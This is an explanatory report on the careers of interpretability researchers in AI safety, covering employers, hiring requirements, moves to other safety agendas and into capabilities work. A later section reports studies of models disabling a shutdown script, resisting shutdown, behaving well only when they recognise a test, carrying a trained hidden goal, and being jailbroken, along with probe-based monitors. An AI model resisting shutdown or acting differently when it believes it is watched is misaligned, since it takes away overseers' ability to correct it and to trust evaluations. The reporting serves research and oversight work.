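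Comparing the larger groups would be somewhat more informative. If the current positions of all 25 *Framework* authors and all 50 of Nanda's alumni were known, and each group's rate were near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the rates would be about ±24 percentage points. Counting only the four people in the 2021 group who did the interpretability research would make the comparison almost useless again.

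These calculations also treat each career as independent evidence, but the careers are closely connected. Nanda wrote one of the papers, trained the third group and employs Conmy, who belongs to the other two groups. Conmy plans to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda can't take on. If Google DeepMind closed its interpretability team, specialists in all three rows of the table would need new jobs at the same time.

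## Which employers hire interpretability specialists?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the start-up Goodfire hire interpretability specialists, as do the UK AI Security Institute, some small non-profits and university research groups. Anthropic appears to be the only one of the four companies to have published the size of its team, which was 18 people in June 2024. The jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise are for people with a research record or long engineering experience, so a single fellowship project would probably not be enough to get one.

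### Anthropic

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) was a recruiting post for engineers. The interpretability team had 18 members and wanted to hire at least five senior engineers and two managers. Its members came from neuroscience, mathematics, biology, physics, data visualisation and software engineering, so the team was open to people from many fields, but none of the seven jobs was for a beginner. Roughly 33 fellows in a single MATS cohort had worked on interpretability the previous winter, and seven jobs would have been enough for only about a fifth of them.

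The team needed engineers because its experiments had grown too large for a newcomer to run on a laptop. By 2023 it was training sparse autoencoders on a model's activations, the numbers a network produces while it processes text. The activations must be shuffled, or the autoencoder learns patterns that come only from their order. This was trivial at first, when they fit on one chip, but the dataset later grew to 100 billion data points, or 100 terabytes. The team split the shuffling into many jobs, but each job had to read the entire dataset to find its share, and shuffling eventually took days.

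The solution was to shuffle in several passes. Each job reads only its own slice of the data, shuffles it and deals it out into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs form one pile, the second files form another, and so on. Each pile is a hundredth of the original size and still needs shuffling. If a job can hold 100 gigabytes in memory, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. Anthropic admitted that this was not a novel problem, but it needed people who could solve many such problems quickly, which an experienced software engineer is more likely to be able to do than someone who has spent three months studying attention heads.

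In 2026 Anthropic has advertised separate interpretability jobs for scientists and engineers. The *Research Scientist, Interpretability* post is for people with a strong research record in any field and some work on interpretability, and it pays $350,000 to $850,000. Applicants have to link to their publications, and Anthropic directs those who have none to the engineering post. That post, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, is for people with five to ten or more years of experience building software. It requires no research experience and pays $315,000 to $560,000. Engineers on the team build the systems that record and alter a model's activations. They also help use interpretability in new models' safety audits, which have fixed deadlines.

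A physicist with good papers and one short interpretability project fits the first description, and a database engineer who has never looked inside a neural network may fit the second. A recent graduate with an unpublished fellowship project fits neither very well. The team could therefore grow a great deal without hiring anyone who had come through a fellowship. An engineer new to interpretability who takes the engineering post also counts as an entrant, because it is their first substantial post in the subject.

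### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's own fellowship has fewer formal requirements. Applicants do not need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published work, and former fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. But Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told The Cognitive Revolution that he recalled an acceptance rate of about 2%.

Anthropic's fellowship programme began as a pilot planned for 10 to 15 people over six months. It now lasts four months, and Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Fellows choose among projects proposed by mentors and receive about $15,000 a month for computing. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship. A fellow who arrives without a paper can therefore write the one they need to apply for the research scientist post.

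Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. Anthropic gives no absolute number, but 35% would be 70 people if 200 fellows had finished the programme, or about 53 if 150 had.

Anthropic does not say which teams hired them either. Besides interpretability, the programme covers scalable oversight (ways to supervise models on tasks that people struggle to check), control, security, model welfare and other subjects. One group of fellows built and released a tool that partly traces the internal steps a model takes to reach an output. They would be obvious candidates for the interpretability team, but a fellow who studied blackmail by AI agents would more naturally join another team. Kidd said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which is separate from interpretability, was tripling in size each year, and that team may well have hired many of the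 fellows. The 35% is therefore good evidence that the fellowship leads to safety jobs at Anthropic, but very weak evidence about interpretability jobs.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind has at least two interpretability teams, one run by Nanda and another by Been Kim, Nanda told the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Kim and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess-playing system AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, who could then find moves they had missed before. Neither team appears to have published its size, and counting only Nanda's team would leave out the company's other specialists.

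Nanda wants his team to help test models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. For monitoring, he favours probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a particular idea, such as a harmful request, in a model's activations. Probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses the model. A monitor that doubled the cost of running Gemini, Google's main model, would be hard to justify. It is useful on this team to know when a simple method is enough.

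The best-documented way into the team is Nanda's MATS stream, which Conmy took. Nanda was an independent researcher when AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him shortly before he joined DeepMind. Independent researchers still need a way to show what they can do, and Nanda had already worked on well-known papers.

OpenAI has advertised for a mechanistic interpretability researcher with a strong background in engineering, quantitative reasoning and the research process. The person hired will develop and carry out a research plan, build infrastructure for studying models' internals at scale, and steer the research towards results that are demonstrably useful or that will work on larger models. The job involves considerable independence, so a fellow who has only carried out a mentor's plan would have trouble showing readiness for it.

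### From Apollo to Goodfire

Lee Sharkey has worked as an interpretability specialist for at least three employers. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked on sparse autoencoders as a research engineer at Conjecture, an AI company, then co-founded Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, and is now a principal investigator at Goodfire.

Sharkey continued his research when he moved from Apollo to Goodfire. In January 2025 Apollo published a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's weights, rather than its activations as a sparse autoencoder does, into parts that each carry out a piece of the computation. Sharkey was still using an Apollo address that month. By June his LessWrong profile listed his employer as Goodfire, in London, where his team has continued with a second version of the method.

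It is less clear how many of Sharkey's Apollo colleagues also moved to Goodfire. Sharkey and colleagues listed Stefan Heimersheim and Alejandro Ortega at Apollo in January 2025, but that was before Sharkey's move became public. The evidence shows that he, a founder of Apollo, took his line of research to Goodfire, but not that Apollo's whole interpretability team went.

Goodfire, which sells tools for understanding and changing AI models, has the money to pay for a team of interpretability specialists. It announced a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. Goodfire describes its staff as including founding members of the interpretability efforts at DeepMind and OpenAI, professors on leave, and engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research publication, reports that Tom McGrath co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left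 Google in March 2024 to start a company that would make interpretability useful, and joined Goodfire's other founders.

Goodfire mostly recruits people who already had careers in interpretability or engineering. Under *Senior Leadership*, it also invites interest from people who have built and run large teams. The company has clearly given established specialists another place to work. It may help newcomers indirectly when its recruits leave vacancies at their previous employers, but those employers can also fill them with people from a different research agenda.

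### Government, non-profits and universities

The UK AI Security Institute employs interpretability specialists in Joseph Bloom's model transparency team. Two of Nanda's former fellows lead teams at the institute, so a fellowship can lead to a senior post. The size of the transparency team and the institute's current hiring requirements are less clear.

Non-profits have also hired interpretability specialists, but these employers are small. In late 2023, an index of AI safety agendas on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that EleutherAI, which grew out of an online community of volunteers, had about 12 full-time staff and 50 part-time volunteers working on interpretability. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms in a network during training, had about 10. FAR AI, another non-profit, had at least one author on the 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues. Kidd thought its research scientists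 earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, but said this might have risen. The top of that range is about half the lowest salary in Anthropic's two advertisements, so a specialist may have to accept much lower pay to keep working on interpretability.

The same paper had at least nine authors who worked or studied at universities, including Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv and Melbourne. This shows that specialists can continue interpretability work outside the companies, though the author list doesn't cover every post. Universities usually recruit through doctorates, which take several years but give a newcomer time to build the record that Anthropic wants from its scientists. Students can also combine a doctorate with a fellowship. Wes Gurnee was already a doctoral student at MIT when he worked in Nanda's stream, and he joined Anthropic after finishing.

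### What changed between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 index roughly estimated that 80 full-time researchers worked on "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability at Anthropic, Apollo, DeepMind, OpenAI and various smaller organisations. Adding the other interpretability groups with staff estimates (EleutherAI, Timaeus, the start-up Leap, one independent project and researchers who alter activations to test theories) brings the total to about 123, if nobody appears twice. By the same index's estimates, about 63 people worked on capability evaluations and about 10 on Redwood's control research. Interpretability was therefore one of the larger sources of safety jobs at the time, though the index's compilers warned that it probably contained more than ten errors.

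No equally detailed count seems to exist for late 2026. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda, the host said the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to "potentially hundreds". That figure could include students and part-time researchers, so it can't be compared with the 80. A later index, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), doesn't help much in counting staff either, because the people it names include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

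The changes at individual employers are easier to follow.

| Employer | 2022 to 2024 | Latest known position | Recruits or requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 18 people in June 2024 | Has advertised for scientists and engineers in 2026 | Research record and some interpretability, or long software experience |
| Google DeepMind | Active team; size unknown | At least two teams; sizes unknown | Nanda's MATS stream is one route |
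| OpenAI | Active team; size unknown | Has advertised a research post; size unknown | Engineering, quantitative reasoning and research |
| Apollo Research | Active team; size unknown | Sharkey has left; rest of team unclear | Unknown |
| Conjecture | Active team in November 2022 | Sharkey has left; rest of team unclear | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | Interpretability in 2022, control by late 2023 | Works on control | Not applicable |
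| Goodfire | Not in the 2023 index | Raised over $200 million; size unknown | Experienced researchers and engineers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not in the index's interpretability entries | Has a model transparency team; size unknown | Leader came from a non-profit |

Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022) drew on discussions with researchers at Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and DeepMind. The three large companies still employ interpretability specialists. Redwood has moved to other research, and Sharkey has left both Conjecture and Apollo. Specialists have therefore been less able to rely on small employers for continued work in the field, though three organisations are too few to support a general rule.

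Anthropic's team has probably grown since 2024, given its hiring plans then and its job advertisements since. For DeepMind and OpenAI, there is no good basis for saying whether the number of posts has risen or fallen, and a founding member's departure doesn't show that a team has shrunk.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS asked 31 heads of safety teams and hiring managers what kinds of people they needed, and identified three types from their answers. Iterators run experiments and develop an existing line of research. Connectors turn theoretical ideas about safety into new research agendas. Amplifiers manage people and help a team grow. Kidd gave Nanda as an example of an iterator and Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop AI control, as an example of a connector.

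Most of the jobs are for iterators. This should favour people who enter through interpretability, since they are largely trained to form a hypothesis, change something inside a model and measure the result. Few employers advertise for connectors, because good connectors usually lead an organisation already. A newcomer who wants to be paid to invent a new kind of interpretability will probably need to produce results on someone else's research agenda first.

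Kidd said that organisations of 10 to 30 people were the keenest to find amplifiers. Anthropic's interpretability team fitted this description in 2024, when it had 18 members and was looking for two managers. More recently, Anthropic advertised for a manager who would plan research, recruit and coach staff, and understand the team's technical work in depth, which few people could do straight after a first fellowship.

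The shortage of managers also limits how many iterators a team can take. Kidd believed that one person in Anthropic's Alignment Science team had 18 people reporting to them. Another inexperienced recruit would add to the load on managers, so an employer with plenty of money may still turn down someone who writes good code but is unlikely to lead others soon. Hiring managers told MATS that hiring was extremely hard because applicants did not meet their standard, which helps explain why posts stay unfilled even as applicants are turned away.

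AI coding agents, programs that write and run code with little supervision, are likely to shift demand further towards amplifiers. Kidd expected amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, as agents reduce the technical skill a person needs to contribute. Some companies had already begun to allow AI assistance in coding interviews. He made clear that this prediction depended on how fast AI improved, and at the time most teams still wanted iterators.

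AI agents could both hurt and help newcomers to interpretability. An agent can do much of the Mary and John exercise, so repeating it is weaker evidence of an applicant's ability than it was in 2023. Choosing a good question and noticing when a result is wrong should count for more. Nanda's selection task already works this way, since applicants may use AI however they like provided they find something interesting. However, Anthropic's advertisement for engineers with five to ten years' experience suggests that agents have not yet removed the need for people who understand large computing systems.

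### Posts or preferences

Established researchers have had considerable freedom to remain specialists. Sharkey kept working on interpretability as he changed employers, and McGrath helped build a new employer. For them, preference seems to have mattered at least as much as the availability of jobs.

Newcomers have much less choice. Kidd quoted a figure of about 25% for the annual growth of AI safety as a whole, while applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year. If interest grows by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, the number of interested people per job rises by 20% a year, or 73% over three years. These rates cover all of AI safety, and applying for a fellowship isn't the same as applying for a job. But interpretability is unlikely to be an exception, because it attracted many newcomers and its employers want a lot of experience.

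Despite the shortage, some people can remain specialists without a company post by doing a doctorate or getting a research grant. Independent research was common among respondents to the 2024 MATS survey. People have a better chance of continuing this way if they can live on less money for longer, which depends partly on their preferences and partly on their circumstances.

Whether a newcomer still specializes in interpretability a few years later probably depends more on the available jobs than on the newcomer's preferences. Comparing the offers people received with the ones they accepted would test this directly, but no employer or fellowship appears to publish that data. If a former fellow applied to three interpretability teams, heard nothing, and accepted a job in AI control, her career record would show a move to another safety agenda, just as it would if she had lost interest in interpretability.

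## Why did some move to other safety agendas?

The researchers who have explained why they left interpretability mostly doubted that reverse-engineering neural networks would do enough for safety, or found the work too remote from the questions they cared about. Few have explained themselves, though, and a change of subject can happen in three ways. A researcher may choose a different subject. An employer may change its research, and its staff must then follow or find another job. Or researchers may start to use the word "interpretability" more broadly, in which case someone's work can change a great deal without the person appearing to move.

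### People who changed subject

Joseph Bloom entered AI safety through interpretability. After a degree in computational biology and statistics, he took ARENA's first course and did independent research on decision transformers, networks that choose an agent's next action given the reward it should reach. In *Independent AI Safety Research*, he told his funders that over four months he had studied these networks, shown how to manipulate one's representation of its goal, and then switched to sparse autoencoders. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, he also maintained TransformerLens, a software package for studying the internals of language models, and wrote another package for sparse autoencoders. He was a fellow under Nanda in the winter of 2023-24.

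Bloom's current work is harder to label. In April 2025 he described his group at the UK AI Security Institute, then called the White Box Evaluations team, as primarily a mechanistic interpretability team that dealt with deceptive models. By June 2026 the group had become the Model Transparency team, and he described its general focus as oversight, which includes monitoring models, auditing them and detecting scheming. In one post that spring, he discussed how AI systems may become harder to investigate.

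Bloom's team still looks inside models. Sid Black, a member, has described a tool that runs probes and similar techniques on a single chip 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives. But Bloom's description suggests that interpretability is now one of several methods the team uses, so he has probably moved to another agenda, gradually and within one job. He was working on deception before and after.

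Marius Hobbhahn probably didn't enter AI safety through interpretability, though his case looks similar. MATS's page *Marius Hobbhahn* mentions several interpretability pieces he published, including one on double descent, where a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. But his CV gives the subject of his 2022-23 fellowship as deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and also lists a 2022 grant for independent safety research. He had also worked on AI forecasting at the research organisation Epoch before founding Apollo Research.

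In its founding announcement, Apollo Research named deception as the problem and split its research between interpretability and behavioural evaluations. Hobbhahn told Prospect that both approaches seemed valuable. When Apollo advertised for staff in 2023, he was advising the evaluations researchers and Lee Sharkey was advising the interpretability researchers. Hobbhahn still works on deception, which he studied as a fellow, but now mostly through evaluations. He says he is still interested in interpretability.

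Hobbhahn gives MATS a lot of credit for Apollo. Founders need to know and trust each other, and the fellowship let several of Apollo's see one another's research before they had to commit. The colleagues he met there seem to have mattered to him at least as much as what he learned about interpretability.

Daniel Tan gives more personal reasons for moving away. After six months on mechanistic interpretability, he considered himself reasonably competent but hadn't got very far. He blamed a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste, but thought motivation was the biggest problem. Improving methods for analysing large matrices felt too remote from the conceptual questions he cared about. He was more excited by testing existing interpretability work for weaknesses.

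Some of these problems were fixable. With a better mentor, Tan might have stayed, or he might just have taken longer to discover that he disliked the work.

### Employers that changed subject

Redwood Research had turned from interpretability to AI control by late 2023. Buck Shlegeris had led its interpretability research while he was chief technology officer, according to his introduction on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

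The closest thing to an explanation is *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between Nanda, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood. One view expressed there was that mechanistic interpretability was far from its ambitious goal and probably far from being useful, while some other ways of using a model's internals looked more exciting. The participants also discussed whether research needs a careful theory of impact from the start, or whether a promising lead and some feedback from reality are enough. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie, writing from outside Redwood, suspected that Redwood had stopped its interpretability work because other methods could do the same jobs better. His guess is consistent with the dialogue but unconfirmed.

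Redwood doesn't seem to have stopped because it was bad at interpretability. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an anonymous series from 2023, rated its Mary and John paper as more novel and more rigorous than the main outputs of Conjecture, the other organisation that changed direction around then.

Conjecture was more open about its change. It began in 2022 with interpretability and more conceptual research, and in February 2023 it announced "cognitive emulation" as its new primary direction, according to its *Latest Articles*. It aimed to build AI systems with limited abilities that reason in human-like steps, instead of systems that produce good answers for reasons nobody can follow. The company continued some interpretability work at first, and in May 2023 it published a new method for finding out what the components of a network do.

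Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, gave two reasons for doubting interpretability in a talk at MIT that March, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023). The first was that an advanced system would keep learning and do much of its thinking outside itself. If an agent kept its plans in a set of files and revised them every day, a researcher who understood every weight in its network would still need to read and understand the files. Leahy also argued that most mechanistic interpretability would help people build more capable systems rather than oversee them. He was making a general case against the research, so these may not be all of the company's reasons for changing direction.

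*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* reports that many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, left after the change. The critique was anonymous and hostile to Conjecture, but individual careers support this claim. Dan Braun, who had worked mostly on mechanistic interpretability at Conjecture, became a founding member of Apollo, where he and Sharkey continued to work on it. Black, who co-founded Conjecture and worked on interpretability with Sharkey there, is now on Bloom's team.

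Among the careers that are easiest to trace, the person in charge of interpretability at Redwood helped to lead the new research, while the specialists at Conjecture changed employer and kept working on interpretability. They could do this partly because Apollo was starting up. Someone who joined a small organisation with no such alternative nearby would have had to change subject or leave.

### When "interpretability" covers more

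Neel Nanda has stayed in interpretability but has changed his mind about what it can achieve. He told 80,000 Hours that when he entered the field, he hoped to understand everything important inside a model. One early result encouraged him. He trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. By studying its weights, he found that it had learned an elegant method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves.

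He has been more pessimistic since mid-2024 because too much inside a large language model remains unexplained, and deception could be hidden there. He no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model is honest, though he doesn't expect any other method to either. He says he once saw a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

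His team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024 contributed to this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the team judged an autoencoder largely by how accurately it could reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of concepts. The reconstruction error fell, but nobody knew how low it had to be for the autoencoder to be useful for safety. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built from them to outperform ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still good at revealing things inside a model that nobody had thought to look for.

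By the end of 2025 the team had switched to pragmatic interpretability. It now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a task on today's models that would show progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

The team's study of shutdown resistance is a good example of research that would not have counted as interpretability before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it could not both finish the problems and permit the shutdown, and was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence to the prompt that gave shutdown absolute priority,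 the model always complied.

The team didn't examine any activations or weights, but they call this interpretability because they explained the model's behaviour and tested the explanation. The explanation may not hold for every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

A second example does use a model's internals but explains rather little. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers took a pair of contrasting prompts and used the difference between the activations they produced as a direction for "this is a test". If a₁ and a₂ are the two sets of activations, the direction is

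v = a₁ − a₂,

and during the real evaluation the researchers replaced each activation h with h − cv, where c sets the strength of the change. With the model's awareness of testing partly suppressed, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%.

The 8% figure depends on the direction containing only the idea of being tested. If it also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting the direction could have caused some of the misalignment that this seemed to reveal. The DeepMind researchers consider this possible but unlikely. Nanda (2025) used the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simple methods, since subtracting this direction had worked better than far more elaborate methods.

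The DeepMind team sorts research by two questions, whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims to explain the model's behaviour.

| | Aims to explain behaviour | Has another aim |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the internals | Finding the attention heads behind "Mary" | Suppressing awareness of a test |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Finding out why Gemini resisted shutdown | Ordinary training to improve answers |

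The team used to work in the top left box, and its scope now includes every box except the bottom right. It accepts that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability but doesn't think the name is important.

The name affects any count of how many researchers changed agendas. Nanda and Arthur Conmy have both moved at least part of their work to another agenda under the narrow definition, but neither has under the team's own. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff, so a count based on its headings would record a change of agenda for people who had stayed in the same job.

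### What carries over

Experiment design is the skill that carries over best. In the Mary and John exercise, a newcomer changes one name and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. In the shutdown study, the researchers changed the instruction about priority and checked whether the behaviour disappeared. Both require thinking of several explanations and finding a comparison that would rule some of them out. The DeepMind team draws much the same parallel, and adds that this skill is hardly unique to interpretability, although it seems more common there than among people who train frontier models.

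Experience with model internals is rarer, and it qualifies researchers for particular jobs in other agendas. For example, a control team may want a monitor for harmful requests that uses little compute, and someone who has trained probes can build one. In the tests Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) stopped the model from refusing, but its internals still represented the request as harmful, and a probe could detect this. Nanda was cautious about how such probes would perform in real use because nobody had yet tried very hard to fool them.

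Newcomers who learned interpretability on small models are already used to working quickly, a skill that also transfers to other safety agendas. Black and his colleagues ran most of the experiments for one study in two or three days, with AI tools writing much of the code, and warned readers that the work was unpolished. The DeepMind team aims to know within two weeks whether a new idea shows any promise.

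Detailed knowledge of those small models is much less useful for understanding other models. The DeepMind team doesn't think GPT-2 small is a good place to start exploring, because its quirks may not appear in larger models. Standard techniques can also fail on models that reason at length. Such a model picks each word partly at random and then builds on it, so a method designed to trace one prediction may not explain a decision that took thousands of words.

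Evaluations also require skills that interpretability doesn't teach. A researcher has to invent a situation realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test, and some models can detect when another language model wrote the scenario. Knowing how attention heads copy a name helps little with this. Some habits from interpretability may even get in the way. The DeepMind researchers admit that they, like others in the field, are drawn to fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques when changing the prompt might be enough.

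### Does pragmatic work give up on understanding?

Pragmatic interpretability researchers have to compete with colleagues who use simpler methods. Looking inside a model requires access to its weights, special software and extra time, while rewriting a prompt requires none of these. If a team judges both methods by the same benchmark, rewriting the prompt will often score higher. The team may then drop the work on internals even if it was revealing something about how the model reasons. After a few years, researchers might recognise only better scores as progress, and they would have stopped trying to understand models without ever deciding to.

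The DeepMind team answers that a new method and a new explanation need different tests. Someone who proposes a method for detecting lies should compare it with simpler methods, because the point is to detect lies. Someone who proposes an explanation should use it to predict something that isn't obvious and check the prediction. The shutdown study did this, and it didn't have to outperform another method on a benchmark.

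A task can also measure understanding directly. In one experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and teams competed to find it. Most succeeded, and a team with a sparse autoencoder won easily.

This answers the objection for a single well-chosen project, but less well for the field. The same essay argues that most of interpretability's contributions to safety are methods rather than explanations, because findings about today's models may not hold for future ones. Most projects will therefore still face comparison with simpler methods. Young researchers looking for jobs will notice which kind of result gets attention.

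Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks full understanding is still worth pursuing. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares it to using a debugger to see what a program is doing at each step, instead of guessing from its printed output. The 2022 explanation of the Mary and John sentences involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team's newer approach explains behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new approach, because his team trained special models that are easier to interpret, but he expects it will be possible to extend the technique to existing models.

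Gao also disputes that ambitious work has no way to measure progress. Researchers can replace part of a network with their explanation of it and measure how much worse the network performs. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so there is plenty of room to improve. A commenter replied that large models contain far too much detail for any person to understand fully, and that if Gao would accept a partial understanding, his aim starts to resemble the pragmatic one.

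The two sides disagree less than their essays' titles suggest. Nanda's team wants some people to continue with ambitious reverse-engineering and would welcome a complicated method that worked. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, argues that each gets something important right and misses something. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a field that has given up on finding one true technique and is becoming exciting again. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about what the next researcher should work on, and Nanda's team thinks too many already choose basic science because they enjoy it.

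### A loss to interpretability, a gain to safety

When an interpretability specialist joins an evaluations team, the share of entrants who stayed specialists falls, but the share who stayed in AI safety does not change. The second figure should matter more to anyone who values interpretability mainly as a way to reduce risk. If the DeepMind team is right, some of the people who left reverse-engineering in 2023 had noticed its limits earlier than others.

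Starting in interpretability still has a downside for people who later move to another agenda. A newcomer who spends two years studying the circuits of small models and then moves to evaluations has learned to design experiments, but they might have learned that in evaluations too, while also becoming good at building realistic tests. On the other hand, some people would never have entered AI safety without a subject that appealed to them. Weighing these effects would require comparing similar people who started in different agendas.

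Whether such a move helps safety also depends on how valuable the other agendas are. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, wrote in a comment on the DeepMind essay that mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed agents, were roughly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him. He was unsure whether evaluations and most governance work helped, did harm or made no difference. He also doubted that planning for impact within ten years produces great science, since Newton could not have predicted how his mechanics would be used. In Ngo's view, a talented researcher's move from interpretability to evaluations could easily be a loss to safety.

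Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress comes from incremental work and that such work overall substantially reduces the risk from AI, even though parts of it could backfire. Shah's position seems easier to defend for the moves described here. Bloom and Hobbhahn both went on to look for deception in AI models, the problem interpretability researchers most often cite as their reason for looking inside them.

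## How many moved to capabilities work?

Perhaps one in ten MATS alumni works on capabilities, based on a ratio the head of MATS gave in 2026. There seems to be no separate figure for people who entered through interpretability. Any count also depends on whether it includes safety researchers at the companies that build the most capable models, which employ many of them.

### Three alumni who ticked "capabilities"

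Three alumni selected "capabilities" in MATS's 2024 survey. One described the work as alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, another as pretraining at Anthropic, and the third as start-ups that would boost safety. But in its headline breakdown, MATS counted only one of the 72 respondents as working on capabilities.

The person who does only pretraining counts as having moved to capabilities work, because the main aim of pretraining is to make a model more capable. The founder doesn't, if the description of the start-ups is accurate. The person who combines alignment with pretraining may or may not count, depending on how they split their time. They would if they spent four days a week on pretraining and one on alignment, but not if the split were reversed.

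| What counts as capabilities work | Who counts | Share of the 72 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and nothing else | 1 of the three | 1.4% |
| Any pretraining | 2 of the three | 2.8% |
| Whatever the respondent ticked | All three | 4.2% |
| Any post at a frontier laboratory | 2 of the three, plus every safety researcher at such a company | Unknown, but probably much higher |

Counting every job at a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable models) as capabilities work changes the total by far the most. Seven of Neel Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies in August 2025, and this rule would count all seven as having moved to capabilities. It would also count Gabriel Wu, who attended a mechanistic interpretability bootcamp as a student and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He tells his story in *The case for AI safety capacity-building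 work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS.

AI safety organisations and frontier laboratories overlap heavily as categories of employer. MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025, and one table lists all 15 respondents from the summer 2025 cohort at AI safety organisations and 87% of them at frontier laboratories. The table disagrees with the summary beneath it, so it can't be used as a count, but it does show that the same person can be in both categories.

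Some safety researchers have a reason to prefer the broad rule. Research at a company gets more support if it improves the product, and people may drift towards such projects without noticing how much the company's needs have shaped their choice. But the rule groups someone who looks for deception in a model with someone who makes the next model bigger. The aim of the job is a better test, though alumni lists and LinkedIn profiles seldom give the details it requires.

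### Eight safety jobs for every capabilities job

Ryan Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, gave the ratio of eight to one in an online discussion of the Coefficient Giving essay. The essay was published by 14 March 2026, so his comment probably dates from that spring. He based the ratio on MATS's "longitudinal" career data, but did not say how many alumni the data covered, when MATS collected it or which jobs counted as capabilities work.

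MATS reported in its call for summer 2026 that about 80% of its 446 fellows work in AI safety or security. If the 8-to-1 ratio of safety to capabilities work describes the same people, then about 10% work on capabilities and the remaining 10% do something else. That would be about 357 people in safety, 45 in capabilities and 45 elsewhere. These figures are calculated from the percentages, and nobody has counted how many fellows work on capabilities.

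The two figures may well describe different groups. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that the 80% includes independent researchers who live on grants, whereas his ratio compares people employed in safety roles with people employed in capabilities roles. In the 2024 survey, 49% of respondents had a post or internship in alignment or control. Applying his eight-to-one ratio to that 49% puts only about 6% in capabilities. However, alumni who joined a pretraining team may be harder for MATS to trace than those who stayed in touch with the safety field. If the 80% figure is right, the capabilities share can't exceed 20%.

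Start-ups add to the uncertainty. About 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, according to MATS's call. If half of these founders were building products that mainly made AI more useful to customers, the implied capabilities share would rise from 10% to 15%.

Much of the apparent change from the 2024 survey's ratio of about 35 to one to eight to one could come from the definition of who counts. If all three people who ticked the box count, the earlier ratio was about 12 to one.

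Forty-five people over roughly eight cohorts is between five and six per cohort, which is still more than MATS expected. In a 2023 defence of its programme, MATS considered it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five typical capabilities researchers. Later cohorts were larger, which explains some of the difference, but the early estimate now looks optimistic.

### Is this much leakage acceptable?

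One commenter on the essay defended MATS with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The commenter considered an even split very pessimistic, and so expected the real effect to be better.

This argument proves less than it seems to. If there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, the ratio improves whenever more than one newcomer in eleven goes into safety. Starting from 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety would improve the ratio slightly, to 10,900 to 1,100, but few people who worry about AI would want to fund it.

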